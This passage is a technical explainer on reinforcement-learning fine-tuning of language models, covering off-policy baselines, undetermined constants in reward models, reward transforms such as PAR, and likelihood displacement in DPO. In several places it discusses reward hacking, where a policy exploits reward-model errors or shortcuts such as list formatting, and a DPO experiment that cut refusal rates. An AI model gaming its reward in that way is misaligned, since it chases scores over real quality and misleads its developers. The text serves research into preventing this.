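A shift of zero gives the ordinary group mean, so uncorrected off-policy training with the most common baseline is exactly at the threshold. But the theory explains only part of the collapse. It predicts that with right-or-wrong rewards, the most frequent right answer to each prompt will survive, so training should reduce variety but not accuracy. Arnal and colleagues reply that a language model needs variety to handle many different problems. The endless drift of the logits may also contribute, since all prompts share the same parameters and pushing one answer without limit can damage others.

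### Letting the push on failures fade

Le Roux and colleagues trace the instability to the off-policy objective, which has no upper limit when rewards are 1 and −1 and there is no baseline. The objective rises toward infinity as the probability of any failed response in the data approaches zero, so training keeps lowering the probability of responses that the model has long stopped producing. On-policy training avoids this because those responses no longer appear among the samples.

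They consider lowering the baseline a poor fix. The objective is guaranteed to be bounded only if the baseline is no higher than the lowest reward, here −1. With the baseline at −1, every failure has an advantage of zero, and training only imitates the successes. This is consistent with the proof that AsymRE converges for any baseline b below V, because when b lies between the lowest reward and V, the probabilities converge while the logits and the objective keep growing.

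The classical alternative is importance weighting, which multiplies each sample's update by π(y)/μ(y). Since μ(y) · π(y)/μ(y) = π(y), this restores the on-policy average exactly, and the baseline cancels again. But the weighted updates can have high variance, because a response's weight is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 1 per cent more likely, the weight is about 21,000.

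Le Roux and colleagues propose TOPR (Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE), which applies the importance weight only to failures and caps it at 1. A failure whose probability has fallen from 0.2 to 0.02 counts a tenth as much as before. Successes always count in full, so the model can still learn quickly from a good answer to which it currently assigns a low probability.

The TOPR experiments used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, with rewards of 1 and −1 and no baseline. Uncorrected REINFORCE improved at first but then collapsed, and most of its answers were degenerate by the end, while TOPR kept improving. Training on successes alone was stable but produced a substantially less accurate model, which supports the objection to very low baselines.

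Ordinary importance weights, which have no cap, did as well as TOPR in the standard set-up. But when failures made up 60 per cent of the data and the limit on gradient size was much looser, training with ordinary weights raised the share of bad solutions from 12 to 31 per cent, while TOPR still improved the model.

The choice of baseline still matters in TOPR. With rewards of 1 and −1, a baseline of b gives each success a weight of 1 − b and each failure a weight of 1 + b. Le Roux and colleagues varied b on one dataset with 10 per cent successes and another with 50 per cent. In both, accuracy peaked when successes made up about 10 to 20 per cent of the total weight.

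Using the dataset's average reward as the baseline always gives successes half the weight. A higher baseline gives them less, and TOPR works best when they have less than half, so its best baseline is above the average. For the dataset with 50 per cent successes, whose average reward is 0, the best baseline is between about 0.6 and 0.8. Uncorrected training collapses with baselines that high. How high the baseline can safely be therefore depends on whether the method pushes less hard against failures as the model becomes less likely to produce them.

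### The baseline that a KL penalty requires

Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, ask which off-policy updates are consistent, meaning that the average update leaves the best policy unchanged. Without a KL penalty, a consistent update needs importance weights for whole responses, and at the best policy these weights must be proportional to π(y)/μ(y) wherever the reward differs from the baseline. With a KL penalty, an update can be consistent without these weights if its baseline takes one particular value at the best policy.

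The three-response example of KL-regularised training shows why. Under its optimal policy, every response had the same penalised reward (reward minus log-ratio) of 0.68. If the update uses this penalised reward with a baseline of 0.68, every advantage is zero at the optimum, so the policy stays there whichever policy supplied the samples. With a baseline of 0.5, every advantage would be 0.18, and the update would pull the policy away from the optimum towards μ.

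The trainer doesn't need to know the value 0.68 in advance, because the group mean of the penalised rewards equals it at the optimum. Cao and colleagues show that the resulting update, a variant of GRPO, amounts to reducing the variance of the penalised reward among responses to the same prompt.

Consistency is a strict criterion. In the two-action example with b = 0.2 and no penalty, the update is inconsistent because the logits never stop moving, even though the policy ends up always choosing the better action. In the three-response table, however, a baseline of 0.3 leads to the wrong response.

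The argument for the KL route assumes that the text so far and the next token fully determine the next state. This holds for ordinary text generation but not for an agent whose tools return unpredictable results. The reference policy must also assign nonzero probability to every response that the behaviour policy can produce.

Cao and colleagues make further assumptions to show that training on a finite dataset comes close to the optimum. They assume that the set of policies under consideration is finite and contains the optimal one, that every policy's log-probabilities stay within a fixed bound of the reference policy's, and that the data cover the responses of every policy in the set.

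### A lower baseline as pessimism

Old samples are unlikely to cover every policy, because they contain little information about responses that the behaviour policy rarely gave. A learner can easily overestimate how good those responses are. The standard remedy in reinforcement learning from fixed data is pessimism, which means assuming the worst about responses with little data.

Cao and colleagues prove that lowering the group-mean baseline by a constant δ adds δ times the supervised fine-tuning update on μ's responses. Under their assumptions, the combined objective is equivalent to a game in which the policy seeks a high reward and an opponent picks the least favourable reward function that still roughly fits the data. The opponent has little freedom over the rewards of well-sampled responses and a lot over those of rare ones, so the policy does best by relying on well-sampled responses.

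The guarantee then no longer requires data on every policy. With n prompts, the trained policy's shortfall relative to any policy that the data cover well is of order 1/√n. This result further assumes that blending any two policies in the set, by taking a weighted geometric mean of their probabilities and rescaling, gives another policy in the set. It also still assumes the bound on log-probabilities, and Cao and colleagues concede that the policies in language-model training don't automatically satisfy that bound. The theorem applies to the policy that exactly minimises the loss, which practical training may not find.

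Most importantly, the proof needs the KL penalty. The original AsymRE has none, so the theorem does not explain its experimental results.

### The shift against other corrections

In a later comparison, AsymRE's shifted baseline recovered almost none of the accuracy that GRPO lost on old samples. Lei and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics problems with samples between 64 and 79 updates old. The model averaged 47.2 per cent accuracy over seven benchmarks when trained with AsymRE, and 47.0 per cent with GRPO. With nearly fresh samples, GRPO had reached 57.8 per cent.

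Lei and colleagues' own method, MinPRO (Minimum Prefix Ratio), scored 58.3. It weights each token by its probability ratio times the smallest ratio among the tokens before it. This approximates the full importance weight without multiplying thousands of ratios.

The comparison measures peak accuracy and provides little evidence about stability. Lei and colleagues report each method's best checkpoint, so a later collapse doesn't affect the result, even though the main purpose of the shift is to prevent collapse. They also had to adapt AsymRE to a set-up that normalises rewards within each group. Decugis and colleagues' study doesn't settle the question either, because they class the method as biased towards failures, which corresponds to raising the baseline instead of lowering it.

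### Derived and tuned values

With a KL penalty and no importance weights, the group mean of penalised rewards can now be derived as the baseline. With full importance weights, any baseline gives the correct gradient on average, and the choice affects only the noise. With neither importance weights nor a KL penalty, theory gives no best value, but the baseline should stay below the behaviour policy's average reward, and below the lowest reward to keep the objective bounded.

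The recommended shift of −0.1 and TOPR's share of 10 to 20 per cent for successes both come from tuning. Cao and colleagues' theorem gives a shift of (m − 1)/(2m√n) for n prompts with m responses each, which is about 0.0044 for 10,000 prompts with eight responses each. Arnal and colleagues' 0.1 applies to rewards of 1 and −1, so it corresponds to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, about eleven times the theorem's shift in this example. The theorem's shift also shrinks as the number of prompts grows, while a tuned constant stays the same.

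## The undetermined constant in a reward model

When a program checks the answers, a reward of 0 or 1 has a fixed meaning. Summaries and advice have no such check, so their reward often comes from a reward model. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model, still includes a stage that uses one. Reward models are trained on human comparisons, which leave a constant in the scores undetermined.

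### What comparisons determine

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model of preference. In Lambert's presentation, each item has a positive strength p, and item i beats item j with probability pᵢ/(pᵢ + pⱼ). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score r gives, for two responses to a prompt x,

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)).

Two responses with equal scores each win half the time, and a response that scores 2 points more than another wins 88 per cent of the time. Training minimises the average of

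−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ),

where y⁺ is the response that the annotator preferred and y⁻ the one that lost.

Suppose annotators prefer response A to response B three times out of four. The loss is lowest when A scores log 3, or about 1.1, more than B. Scores of 1.1 and 0 achieve this, and so do 101.1 and 100. Adding any constant C(x) to all the scores for a prompt x doesn't change the differences between them, so it doesn't change the loss. C(x) can be different for every prompt as long as annotators only compare responses to the same prompt.

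In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) describe the Bradley-Terry model as assuming that each response has a fixed true value, that each annotator perceives this value with some personal error, and that the difference between two such errors follows a logistic distribution. With some added smoothness assumptions, they prove that a neural network trained on enough comparisons recovers the true values up to an additive constant.

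A trained network still outputs definite numbers, so accidents of training determine the constant. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, reproduced OpenAI's early work on summarising Reddit posts and trained each reward model with four random seeds. At 2.8 billion parameters, accuracy on held-out comparisons was 66.9 per cent, with a standard deviation across seeds of 0.3 points. The average score was 0.93, with a standard deviation of 2.39. Models with almost the same accuracy therefore had very different zero points.

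### Where the constant cancels

The constant has no effect on the KL-regularised solution, because each prompt's Z absorbs it. It also cancels out of a group-mean advantage. If four responses to a prompt score 3, 1, 0 and 0, their advantages are 2, 0, −1 and −1. Adding 10 to every score raises the mean by 10 and leaves the advantages unchanged.

Subtracting a batch-wide mean removes only the average of the prompts' constants. Suppose half the responses in a batch are to a prompt with a constant of 3, and half are to a prompt with a constant of −3. The advantage is then 3 points too high for every response to the first prompt and 3 points too low for every response to the second. On fresh samples this adds noise but no bias, since the error is the same for all responses to a prompt. On old samples without importance weights, it pulls the policy towards imitating the behaviour policy on the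 first prompt and pushes it away on the second.

The constant C(x) causes no problem when other reward terms are added to the score. For instance, *Rufus-Air* adds a linear length penalty to the reward model's score. How strongly the penalty discourages long responses depends on its size relative to the differences between scores, and C(x) doesn't change those differences.

### How it comes back

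The constant no longer cancels once training applies a curved function to the score, such as log σ(r), which is nearly straight for very negative scores and flattens out for high ones. The table applies this function to the three responses from the first section, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, reference probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and β = 1.

| Reward used in training | Prompt constant | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
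|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | any | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| log σ(score) | −5 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| log σ(score) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| log σ(score) | +5 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

With a constant of −5, the transformation leaves the scores almost unchanged, so training proceeds as usual. With +5, all three scores lie on the flat part of the curve, and the best policy is practically the same as the reference policy. Yet these reward models fit the human comparisons equally well.

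Taking the minimum over several reward models has a similar problem. Developers take the minimum to limit reward hacking, in which a policy earns high scores by exploiting a reward model's errors. Suppose one model scores responses A and B at 2 and 0, and a second scores them at 1 and 2. The minimum is 1 for A and 0 for B, so A ranks higher. Subtracting 3 from both of the second model's scores changes them to −2 and −1. The second model then sets both minimums, −2 for A and −1 for B, so B ranks higher.

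Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that the undetermined constant makes the minimum and median over reward models meaningless. The mean still works, because the constants combine into another constant. They also tried the mean minus the standard deviation, which penalises disagreement between the models. This too needs comparable constants, because shifting one model's rewards changes the measured disagreement.

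Their remedy is to add a small multiple of

( r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻) )²

to the loss for each comparison, which pulls the midpoint of the two scores towards zero. If a prompt has only one comparison, this fixes the constant without changing the gap between the scores. (With several overlapping comparisons, it also compresses the gaps slightly.) It is purely a convention, since two dreadful responses to one prompt have the same midpoint as two excellent responses to another. But an ensemble only needs its members to agree on a zero for each prompt, and for that a convention is enough.

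With the constants fixed, ensembles of five models resisted reward hacking better than single models did, especially when the members came from separate pretraining runs. They did not eliminate it, because all five models sometimes made the same error. Two models from different pretraining runs still gave their highest scores to different responses, out of 16, more than half the time. The constants can't explain this disagreement, because adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change which response scores highest.

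*ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024) describes a less targeted version of the remedy. The scores fluctuated widely during reward-model training, so the developers added a term resembling an L2 penalty, which pulls every score towards zero. For a pair with scores a and b, such a penalty is a² + b², which equals half of (a + b)² + (a − b)². The (a + b)² term fixes the level of the scores, as in Eisenstein and colleagues' method, but the (a − b)² term shrinks the gap that the comparisons are supposed to determine.

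Fixed thresholds and comparisons between prompts also depend on the constant. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that a single reward score is not a probability of being correct, and that uses such as safety gating need an extra calibration layer. If the constant varies between prompts, a layer that takes only the score as input won't be enough, because a score of 1 could belong to the best response to one prompt and the worst response to another.

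*Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) saves compute by comparing prompts. Its method predicts each prompt's average reward and uses quantiles of the predictions to choose which prompts to train on. On a dialogue dataset, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.7 to 0.8 with the measured averages. That is weak evidence that the averages measure anything about difficulty, because C(x) depends only on the prompt and a predictor can learn it too. The training results are better evidence, since training ran 1.24 times as fast as with uniform sampling and final performance rose from 17.4 to 18.1, so the constants evidently didn't obscure the useful information.

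### A fixed score for responses that never end

A language model finishes a response by producing a special end token. A response that reaches the length limit first may have no valid score, because developers often train the reward model to give its score at the end token. Huang and colleagues therefore gave every unfinished summary a reward of −1, as they believe OpenAI's original work did. How severe this penalty is depends on where the reward model's zero point is set.

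They first shifted the scores so that human-written reference summaries averaged zero. OpenAI did the same for InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) explains that the reward-model loss is invariant to shifts, so the developers added a bias that gave human demonstrations a mean score of 0. On its own, this shift is a convention and can't change the KL-regularised solution. Combined with a fixed penalty, it becomes a judgement about which summaries are worse than an unfinished one. If the constant were the same for every prompt, a summary scoring −1 would beat a typical human one 27 per cent of the time, and the rule would rank an unfinished summary above any finished one that scored lower than that.

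A single shift for the whole model can't correct differences between prompts. For a post by someone in a relationship who had fallen for a friend, one of Huang and colleagues' reward models scored the human summary at −1.66 and a finished summary from the model before reinforcement learning at −3.42. If the penalty for not finishing were a score of −1, the policy would have received more reward for an unfinished summary than for either.

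The policies still learned to finish their responses. After reinforcement learning, the summary of the same post scored 2.87, far above the penalty of −1. The danger is greatest early in training and on prompts with a low constant, before the policy has found finished responses that score above the penalty.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) uses a penalty of −10 instead, which leaves a wider margin. It also reports that PPO worked well with reward models whose scores had very different ranges. But a large penalty can cause a problem under a group-mean baseline. Suppose three finished responses score 1, 1.5 and 2, and a fourth never ends and gets −10. The group mean is −1.375, so the worst finished response gets an advantage of 2.375 and the best gets 3.375. The update mostly teaches the policy to finish, and in a single batch it reinforces the worst finished response about 70% as strongly as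 the best. A designer could instead place the penalty a fixed distance below the lowest finished score for the same prompt. The penalty would then shift with C(x), so the constant would cancel.

### The log-sigmoid of the centred reward

Designers sometimes want a curved function because raw scores reward improvement without limit. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) derives a suitable curve from a definition of what training should achieve.

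They suppose that each response is either good or not, and that training should make good responses more likely. By Bayes' rule, the reference policy restricted to good responses gives each response a probability proportional to

π₀(y) · P(good | x, y).

Raising the second factor to the power 1/β adjusts how strongly training favours good responses. The KL-regularised solution is proportional to π₀(y) · exp(u(x, y)/β) for a reward u. The two agree if

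u(x, y) = log P(good | x, y).

It remains to say what "good" means. Wang and colleagues call a response good if it would be preferred to a chosen reference response. The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability of that, so the reward becomes

u(x, y) = log σ( r(x, y) − r_ref(x) ),

where r_ref(x) is the reference response's score. Any prompt constant appears in both scores and cancels before the curve can act on it.

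Suppose one response beats the reference with probability 0.99 and another with probability 0.999. Their raw scores differ by about 2.3, so with β = 1, training on raw scores multiplies the odds of the second response relative to the first by about 10. With the transformed reward, the factor is 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. If the reference is already good, people would hardly notice the difference between the two responses, and a learned reward model probably can't measure it reliably. Far below the reference, the curve is almost straight, so training still strongly favors improvements to bad responses.

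The reference response determines where improvement stops mattering. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that", thereby treating a response as harmless enough once it is at least as harmless as a refusal. A refusal would be too low a standard for helpfulness, so they used the estimated 85th percentile of scores for responses from the model before reinforcement learning. To estimate it, they sampled 64 responses per prompt, fitted a normal distribution to their scores, and trained predictors of its mean and standard deviation.

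Choosing a percentile requires a different judgement, about how much improvement to aim for. If all 64 responses are poor, the 85th percentile is poor too, and the reward starts to flatten before the policy produces anything acceptable.

Wang and colleagues tested the transformation on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, using reward models with 220 million parameters. They trained separate policies for helpfulness and harmlessness at several strengths of the KL penalty. At every distance from the starting policy, the transformed reward led to higher win rates than the raw one, as measured by both a larger reward model and a prompted language model. Policies trained on the transformed reward also relied less on the shortcuts of formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional.

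An ablation on helpfulness tested the two parts of the method separately. Centring the score without the log-sigmoid made no difference to the results, as expected, because the shift cancels. Applying the log-sigmoid without centring, which sets the reference score to 0 for every prompt, gave worse results than using raw scores. As the table above shows, training then stops too early if a prompt's scores lie far above 0, and the transformation has no effect if they lie far below 0.

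### Combining reward models for different qualities

The transformation can also be used to combine reward models for several qualities. If the judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent for a given prompt and response, the probability that the response is good in both respects is the product of the two probabilities, and the logarithm of that product is the sum of the two transformed rewards. Adding the transformed rewards therefore favours responses that are good in both respects, whereas adding raw scores lets a high score on one quality make up for a low score on the other.

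Suppose one response beats its reference with probability 0.9 on each of two qualities, and another does so with probability 0.45 on one and 0.99 on the other. Their raw scores have the same sum, so training on that sum favors neither response. The products of the probabilities are 0.81 and about 0.45, so with β = 1, training on the transformed sum multiplies the odds of the balanced response over the other by 1.8.

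Prompt constants cancel in the raw sum, so they are not the problem with it, but they would return if one transformed the scores without centring them. After centring, the references act as weights. A lower reference for helpfulness makes that reward flatten sooner, so training focuses more on harmlessness. Wang and colleagues set the helpfulness reference at the 75th percentile when they trained a policy on both qualities. When they instead picked the best of up to 191 samples, they used the median for both.

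The transformed sum beat the best weighted sum of raw scores in both settings. The result for picking samples is clearer evidence for the combination method, because the chosen responses still come from the starting model and there is less room for reward hacking.

### Preference As Reward

The log-sigmoid has no lower limit, so a very bad response can still receive an enormous negative reward. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, drop the logarithm. Their method, Preference As Reward (PAR), uses

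(1/M) · Σ σ( r(x, y) − r(x, yₘ) ),

where y₁ to y_M are responses sampled from the reference policy. The reward is the reward model's predicted probability that the new response beats a reference response, averaged over the M references.

PAR transforms high scores much like the log-sigmoid does but penalizes low ones less. If two responses beat a single reference with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.01, then at β = 1 the log-sigmoid multiplies the odds of the better response over the worse one by 10, while PAR multiplies them by about 1.01. Fu and colleagues argue that bounded rewards such as PAR's are easier for PPO's critic to predict, which keeps the updates stable.

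They trained Gemma2-2B, a small open-weight model from Google, with PPO and compared several methods after one pass through the data. A language model then judged the policies' responses against those of the model before reinforcement learning.

| Reward | Length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) | Score on MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 50.0 | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1 | 1.93 |
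| L2 penalty in reward-model training | 0.0 | 1.45 |
| Log-sigmoid of centred score | 47.6 | 4.82 |
| Score rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0 | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8 | 5.06 |

The L2 penalty, which pulls scores towards zero while the reward model trains, did not prevent the collapse. Centring did matter for PAR itself. A sigmoid of the uncentred score performed substantially worse than PAR, even when PAR had only one reference response per prompt, which worked about as well as ten.

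The comparison with raw scores overstates what the sigmoid contributes. The KL penalty was very weak (coefficient 0.005), and Fu and colleagues found in another experiment that raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate. Rescaling by the running minimum and maximum, which uses no reference responses, came within four points of PAR on AlpacaEval. At any one moment this rescaling is linear, so prompt constants cancel, and its main effect is to shrink rewards relative to the KL penalty. With longer training, however, its win rate declined while PAR's stayed high.

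PAR's advantage also depended on the training algorithm and the model. It helped less under GRPO, which has no critic to destabilise. With Qwen3-4B-Base and GRPO, training on raw scores gave a slightly higher final win rate than PAR, about 84 per cent against 81. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little to improve the best checkpoint of a run. Its main benefit is that performance falls less if training continues somewhat too long.

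Some evidence suggests that the curve flattens in the right place. The predicted probability of beating the reference tracked the judged win rate up to about 0.8. Beyond that, a higher prediction was a poor indicator of quality.

### Comparisons across prompts

Annotators could also compare responses to different prompts. If enough of these comparisons link the prompts, the separate prompt constants reduce to one constant for the whole model. Sun and colleagues note that the Bradley–Terry model allows such comparisons. They argue that these comparisons improve annotation accuracy, because people make fewer mistakes when two responses differ more in quality, and responses to different prompts differ more on average.

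Suppose the true values of responses vary around each prompt's average with a variance of 1. In Sun and colleagues' model, an annotator of a certain ability then judges 67.5 per cent of same-prompt comparisons correctly. If the averages also vary between prompts with a variance of 1, the same annotator judges about 72.5 per cent of cross-prompt comparisons correctly. Sun and colleagues prove that cross-prompt comparisons improve accuracy in this way whenever quality on each prompt has a symmetric, single-peaked distribution and annotators' accuracy rises at a diminishing rate with the difference in quality.

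More accurate labels don't necessarily produce a better policy, though. The extra accuracy comes from differences between prompts; for example, almost any response answers an easy question well. A policy can't choose its prompts, and those differences don't affect KL-regularised training. Cross-prompt labels are more clearly useful for thresholds and for choosing prompts, where the constant matters. They also require people to judge consistently whether a good poem is better than a mediocre tax explanation, and the theory assumes they can.

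### Asking whether a response is good enough

Even if only one constant is undetermined for the whole model, the scores don't show which responses are acceptable. Annotators can settle this by labelling responses individually, for example as toxic or not. Eisenstein and colleagues note that reward models trained on such labels have no undetermined constant. However, the labels must be absolute, not relative to another response. Sun and colleagues also consider classifiers that label each response in a comparison as a winner or a loser. Every comparison has one of each, so a score of zero from these classifiers still only means that a response wins about half the time.

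Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, keep the comparisons but let annotators reject every response on offer. Their model gives rejection a score of 0, so the probability of choosing response i is

exp(rᵢ) / ( 1 + Σ exp(rⱼ) ),

with the sum over the responses on offer. A response's score is now the log of its odds against rejection, and a positive score means that an average annotator would accept it. The standard can differ between prompts, since people may tolerate small errors in a story that they wouldn't tolerate in a factual answer. An earlier preference dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, had included a label for cases where neither response was valid, but its creators used it only to filter out data.

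The new zero would not affect ordinary KL-regularised training, because it shifts all the scores for a prompt equally. It matters when a system has to decide whether to return a response. Best-of-N sampling generates N responses and returns the highest-scoring one, which may still be unacceptable. Rho and Lee's system generates small batches, stops once a response passes a calibrated threshold, and can return nothing if none does. In a test on the sentiment of film reviews, it returned 70 per cent fewer unacceptable responses than best-of-N. When tuned for speed instead, it was 22 per cent faster on average.

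The position of the zero depends on how the labels were sampled. Suppose annotators see one response at a time and reject 20 per cent of them, and a developer rebalances the data so that rejections make up half. Every score then falls by log 4, about 1.4, according to Rho and Lee's formula. A response that four out of five annotators would accept now scores 0, on the border of rejection, even though the ranking hasn't changed.

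## Zero points in training directly on preferences and labels

A developer can also skip the reward model and train the policy on the comparisons themselves. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, starts from the KL-regularised solution and solves it for the reward:

r(y) = β · log( π₁(y) / π₀(y) ) + β · log Z.

Every policy is therefore the best policy for some reward, namely β times its log-ratio to the reference policy, plus a prompt constant. DPO puts this implied reward into the Bradley–Terry loss. The constant cancels, and the loss for a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻ is

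−log σ( β · log( π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺) ) − β · log( π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻) ) ).

### What the difference leaves free

Multiplying the policy's probabilities for both responses by the same factor adds the same amount to both log-ratios, so the DPO loss doesn't change. Guo, Li and Chen (2025) call this likelihood underdetermination in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*. Adding the same amount to both scores is harmless in a reward model, but DPO computes its scores from the policy's log-probabilities, and any probability the two responses lose goes to other responses.

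Suppose the reference policy gives the preferred and the rejected response a probability of 0.10 each, and β is 1.

| Policy | Preferred response | Rejected response | All other responses | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Both fall | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.18 |
| One rises, one falls | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Only the preferred one rises | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.18 |

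In the last three rows, the preferred response is five times as likely as the rejected one, so the loss is the same. But in the second row, the policy gives the preferred response half as often as before, and the total probability of the other responses, which no annotator has looked at, has risen from 0.80 to 0.94. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that training can keep lowering the loss by making the rejected response less likely, whatever happens to the preferred one. The logarithm favours this because a small change in probability affects the loss more when the probability is already low.

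### Likelihood displacement

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred responses while the loss improves. It calls the displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

The loss permits displacement but doesn't explain why it happens. If every response had its own adjustable number, as in the earlier examples, a DPO step on one pair would raise the preferred response's number and lower the rejected one's by the same amount. The preferred response would then always become more likely. This isn't guaranteed in a language model, because responses share parameters.

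A model scores each possible next word by taking the inner product of its internal state with a vector for that word. Suppose the vectors are (1, 1) for "No", (2, 0) for "Never" and (−1, 1) for "Yes". A DPO step that prefers "No" to "Never" moves the internal state along the difference of their vectors, (−1, 1). This changes the score of "No" by 0, that of "Never" by −2 and that of "Yes" by +2. What "No" and "Never" have in common drops out of the difference, and "Yes" gains the most. (Training also adjusts the word vectors, which does help "No".)

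Razin and colleagues observed this effect in real models. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers, then trained it with DPO on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten prompts, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" lowered the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39, and "No" and "Never" became more likely.

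The experiment on refusals is more worrying because its only aim was to make models safer. Razin and colleagues sampled two responses to each unsafe prompt from the model itself and marked refusals as preferred. The models were already fairly cautious, so for more than 70 per cent of prompts both responses were refusals, and the researchers used a reward model to choose between them. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma-2B-IT, with similar drops on held-out prompts.

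Displacement isn't always a fault. DPO often improves general instruction-following, which Razin and colleagues take as a sign that displacement is mostly benign there. Sometimes a preferred response should also become less likely. According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), DPO raises a response's probability when its true chance of winning exceeds the chance implied by the current policy, so the probability should fall when the implied chance is too high. Displacement is more harmful in mathematics, because few responses are correct. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO made models worse at maths and reasoning. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that a single update can move probability to a third, unwanted response, especially one that was already likely.

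### Remedies

One remedy is to choose better training pairs. Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from their theory. To compute it, they sum the model's internal states over each response, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared norm of the preferred response's sum. In tests on subsets of 512 pairs, the probability of the preferred responses fell more when scores were higher, and rose when scores were low. The number of edits separating the two texts, which earlier work had identified as the cause, did not predict these changes. Training on only the 5 per cent of refusal pairs with the lowest scores (adjusted for response length) prevented the fall in refusals, and raised the refusal rate more than the common alternative of adding a supervised fine-tuning term for the preferred response.

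That alternative constrains the level directly. Afanasyev and Iov (2026) build on it in *SLIME*. Their loss rewards a high probability for the preferred response, penalises very low probabilities for the rejected response's tokens, and stops widening the gap between the responses once it is large enough. They report better benchmark scores than DPO's on three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The drawback is that rewarding a high probability for the preferred response makes the policy imitate it, even when it was preferred only because the other response was worse.

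Guo and colleagues instead restore the part of a regularising term that DPO leaves out. They show that the DPO loss, averaged over all possible pairs, has the same gradient as a sum of two terms. The first raises or lowers the probability of each response according to how often it wins, and the second pulls all the log-ratios between the policy and π₀ towards one another. The second term needs no labels, and computing it over all responses would hold the policy near π₀. DPO computes it only for the labelled pairs, so the log-ratios of those responses can still rise or fall together.

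Their method, PRO (Proximalized Preference Optimization), lumps all unlabelled responses into one "hyper response", whose probability is one minus the labelled responses' total probability. In the version for pairs, the loss treats the hyper response as tied with each labelled response. For a fivefold gap, the ties add least to the loss when the hyper response's log-ratio is midway between the other two, which gives the third policy in the table. Real responses of several hundred tokens have tiny probabilities, so the hyper response's log-ratio is almost exactly zero. In practice, PRO therefore sets a zero point at the reference policy's probabilities, with preferred responses above it and rejected ones below.

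When Guo and colleagues trained Pythia-6.9B on Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless responses, responses grew much longer and the win rate fell under DPO, while response length and win rate stayed steady under PRO. On Mistral-7B, with the best β for each method, PRO scored 29.0 on a test of following precise instructions and DPO scored 19.2.

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) changes the KL penalty. That penalty sums π₀(y) · t · log t over all responses, where t is the ratio π(y)/π₀(y). Each term is lowest at t = 1/e, about 0.37, rather than at t = 1. The full sum is still lowest when the policies agree, because lowering one response's probability raises the probability of others. But Pipano and colleagues prove that the same DPO loss follows from a penalty that counts only the responses in the dataset.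 The best policy under that penalty cuts each of these to at most 37 per cent of its reference probability, provided that some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward.

The SquaredPO method uses (log t)²/2 in place of t · log t, which puts the minimum at t = 1. In the experiments, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained to summarise Reddit posts, and win rates were measured against the starting model.

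| Passes through the data | DPO win rate (%) | SquaredPO win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8 | 50.8 |
| 2 | 45.0 | 50.6 |
| 4 | 34.7 | 51.0 |

With DPO, 99.6 per cent of the preferred responses that became less likely during the first pass kept becoming less likely in each of the next three, compared with 4.2 per cent with SquaredPO. However, SquaredPO hardly improved the model, with a win rate of about 51 per cent. A likely reason is that its implied reward, β · log(t)/t, peaks at t = e, so the loss doesn't favour making a preferred response more than about 2.7 times as likely as before, which is a tiny change for a long text.

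### A single label needs a zero

Users who click thumbs up or thumbs down label one response at a time, so there is no paired response whose log-ratio the loss can subtract. The loss has to compare the response's log-ratio with a number instead, and omitting that number is equivalent to setting it to zero.

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) choose that number in *KTO*, short for Kahneman–Tversky Optimization. With r = log( π(y)/π₀(y) ), they assign a labelled response the value

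- λ · σ( β(r − z₀) ) if the label is good,
- λ · σ( β(z₀ − r) ) if the label is bad,

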